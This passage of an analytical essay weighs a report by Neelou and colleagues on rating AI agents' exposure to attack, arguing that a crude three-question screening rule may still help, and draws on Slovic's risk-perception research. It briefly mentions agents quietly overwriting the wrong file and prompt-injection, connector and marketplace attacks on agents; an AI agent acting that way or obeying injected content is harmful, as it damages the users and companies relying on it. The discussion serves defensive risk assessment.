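Neelou and colleagues recommend deciding which agents to look at first by asking whether an agent executes tools and whether a sandbox contains them. They report that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in how much damage an agent could do, but they assigned the damage scores themselves, and the ability to run code makes up a fifth of each score. The 76% therefore measures agreement between two of their own ratings, not how well the questions predict incidents. The two questions are still more useful than the trifecta for ranking agents, because agents on the market differ much more in whether they have a sandbox than in whether they have all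 three trifecta properties.

The scores also depend on what researchers have already examined. Each part of an agent's exposure score starts between 0 and 4 and rises by up to 2 points if someone has published an attack on that product. Two identically built agents could therefore get different scores if researchers had tested only one of them. The report acknowledges this and advises readers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked. It also says that most confirmed attacks outside the laboratory came through connectors, software packages and marketplaces, while most of the dramatic prompt injection attacks were demonstrations by researchers. A buyer who remembered only the 98% figure would probably spend money on prompt injection first.

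### Why a crude rule may still be worth having

A rule that checks too little may still do more good than a better method that is rarely used. In an invented example, a company has 100 dangerous agents. Its specialists can analyse five of them thoroughly and recognise the danger 90% of the time, so they catch four or five. A three-question rule that reaches 80 of the agents and catches only half of those would catch 40. The rule catches more because most of the agents it reaches would otherwise get no review.

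The assessment gives some reason to think that many agents are in this position. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer had the widest exposure and the weakest defences of the ten classes. According to Neelou and colleagues, employees often install such products without going through the purchasing department, so the products miss the company's usual login controls, monitoring and supplier checks. An employee who has heard of the trifecta might at least hesitate before connecting one to a mailbox, but no study seems to have measured how often this happens.

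A rule can be useful in this way without ranking agents. If 98% of agents fail, asking "does it have the trifecta?" mainly reminds people that almost any agent needs a second look. It also produces very few passes for people to misread. But teams may get used to a constant warning, as users of coding agents did with permission prompts, or adjust labels until their agents pass.

Memorable dangers can also draw attention away from common ones. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers, which printed about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The public's estimates of how often each cause kills closely matched the coverage, even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. The coverage may have shaped the estimates, or editors may have printed what readers already feared.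 Among AI agent failures, a stolen password that shows up in a researcher's server log makes a good demonstration, but an agent quietly overwriting the wrong file rarely makes the news.

The most serious objection is that partial protection can encourage people to take larger risks. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which made floods rarer but also encouraged people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then did so much more damage that average yearly losses were higher than before the dams. The same could happen with agents. If a rule halves the number of serious incidents, but teams give passing agents so much more access that each incident does three times as much damage, total damage rises by 50%. A company can avoid this by using the rule to decide which agents need a closer look, and by not treating a pass as a reason to give an agent more access.
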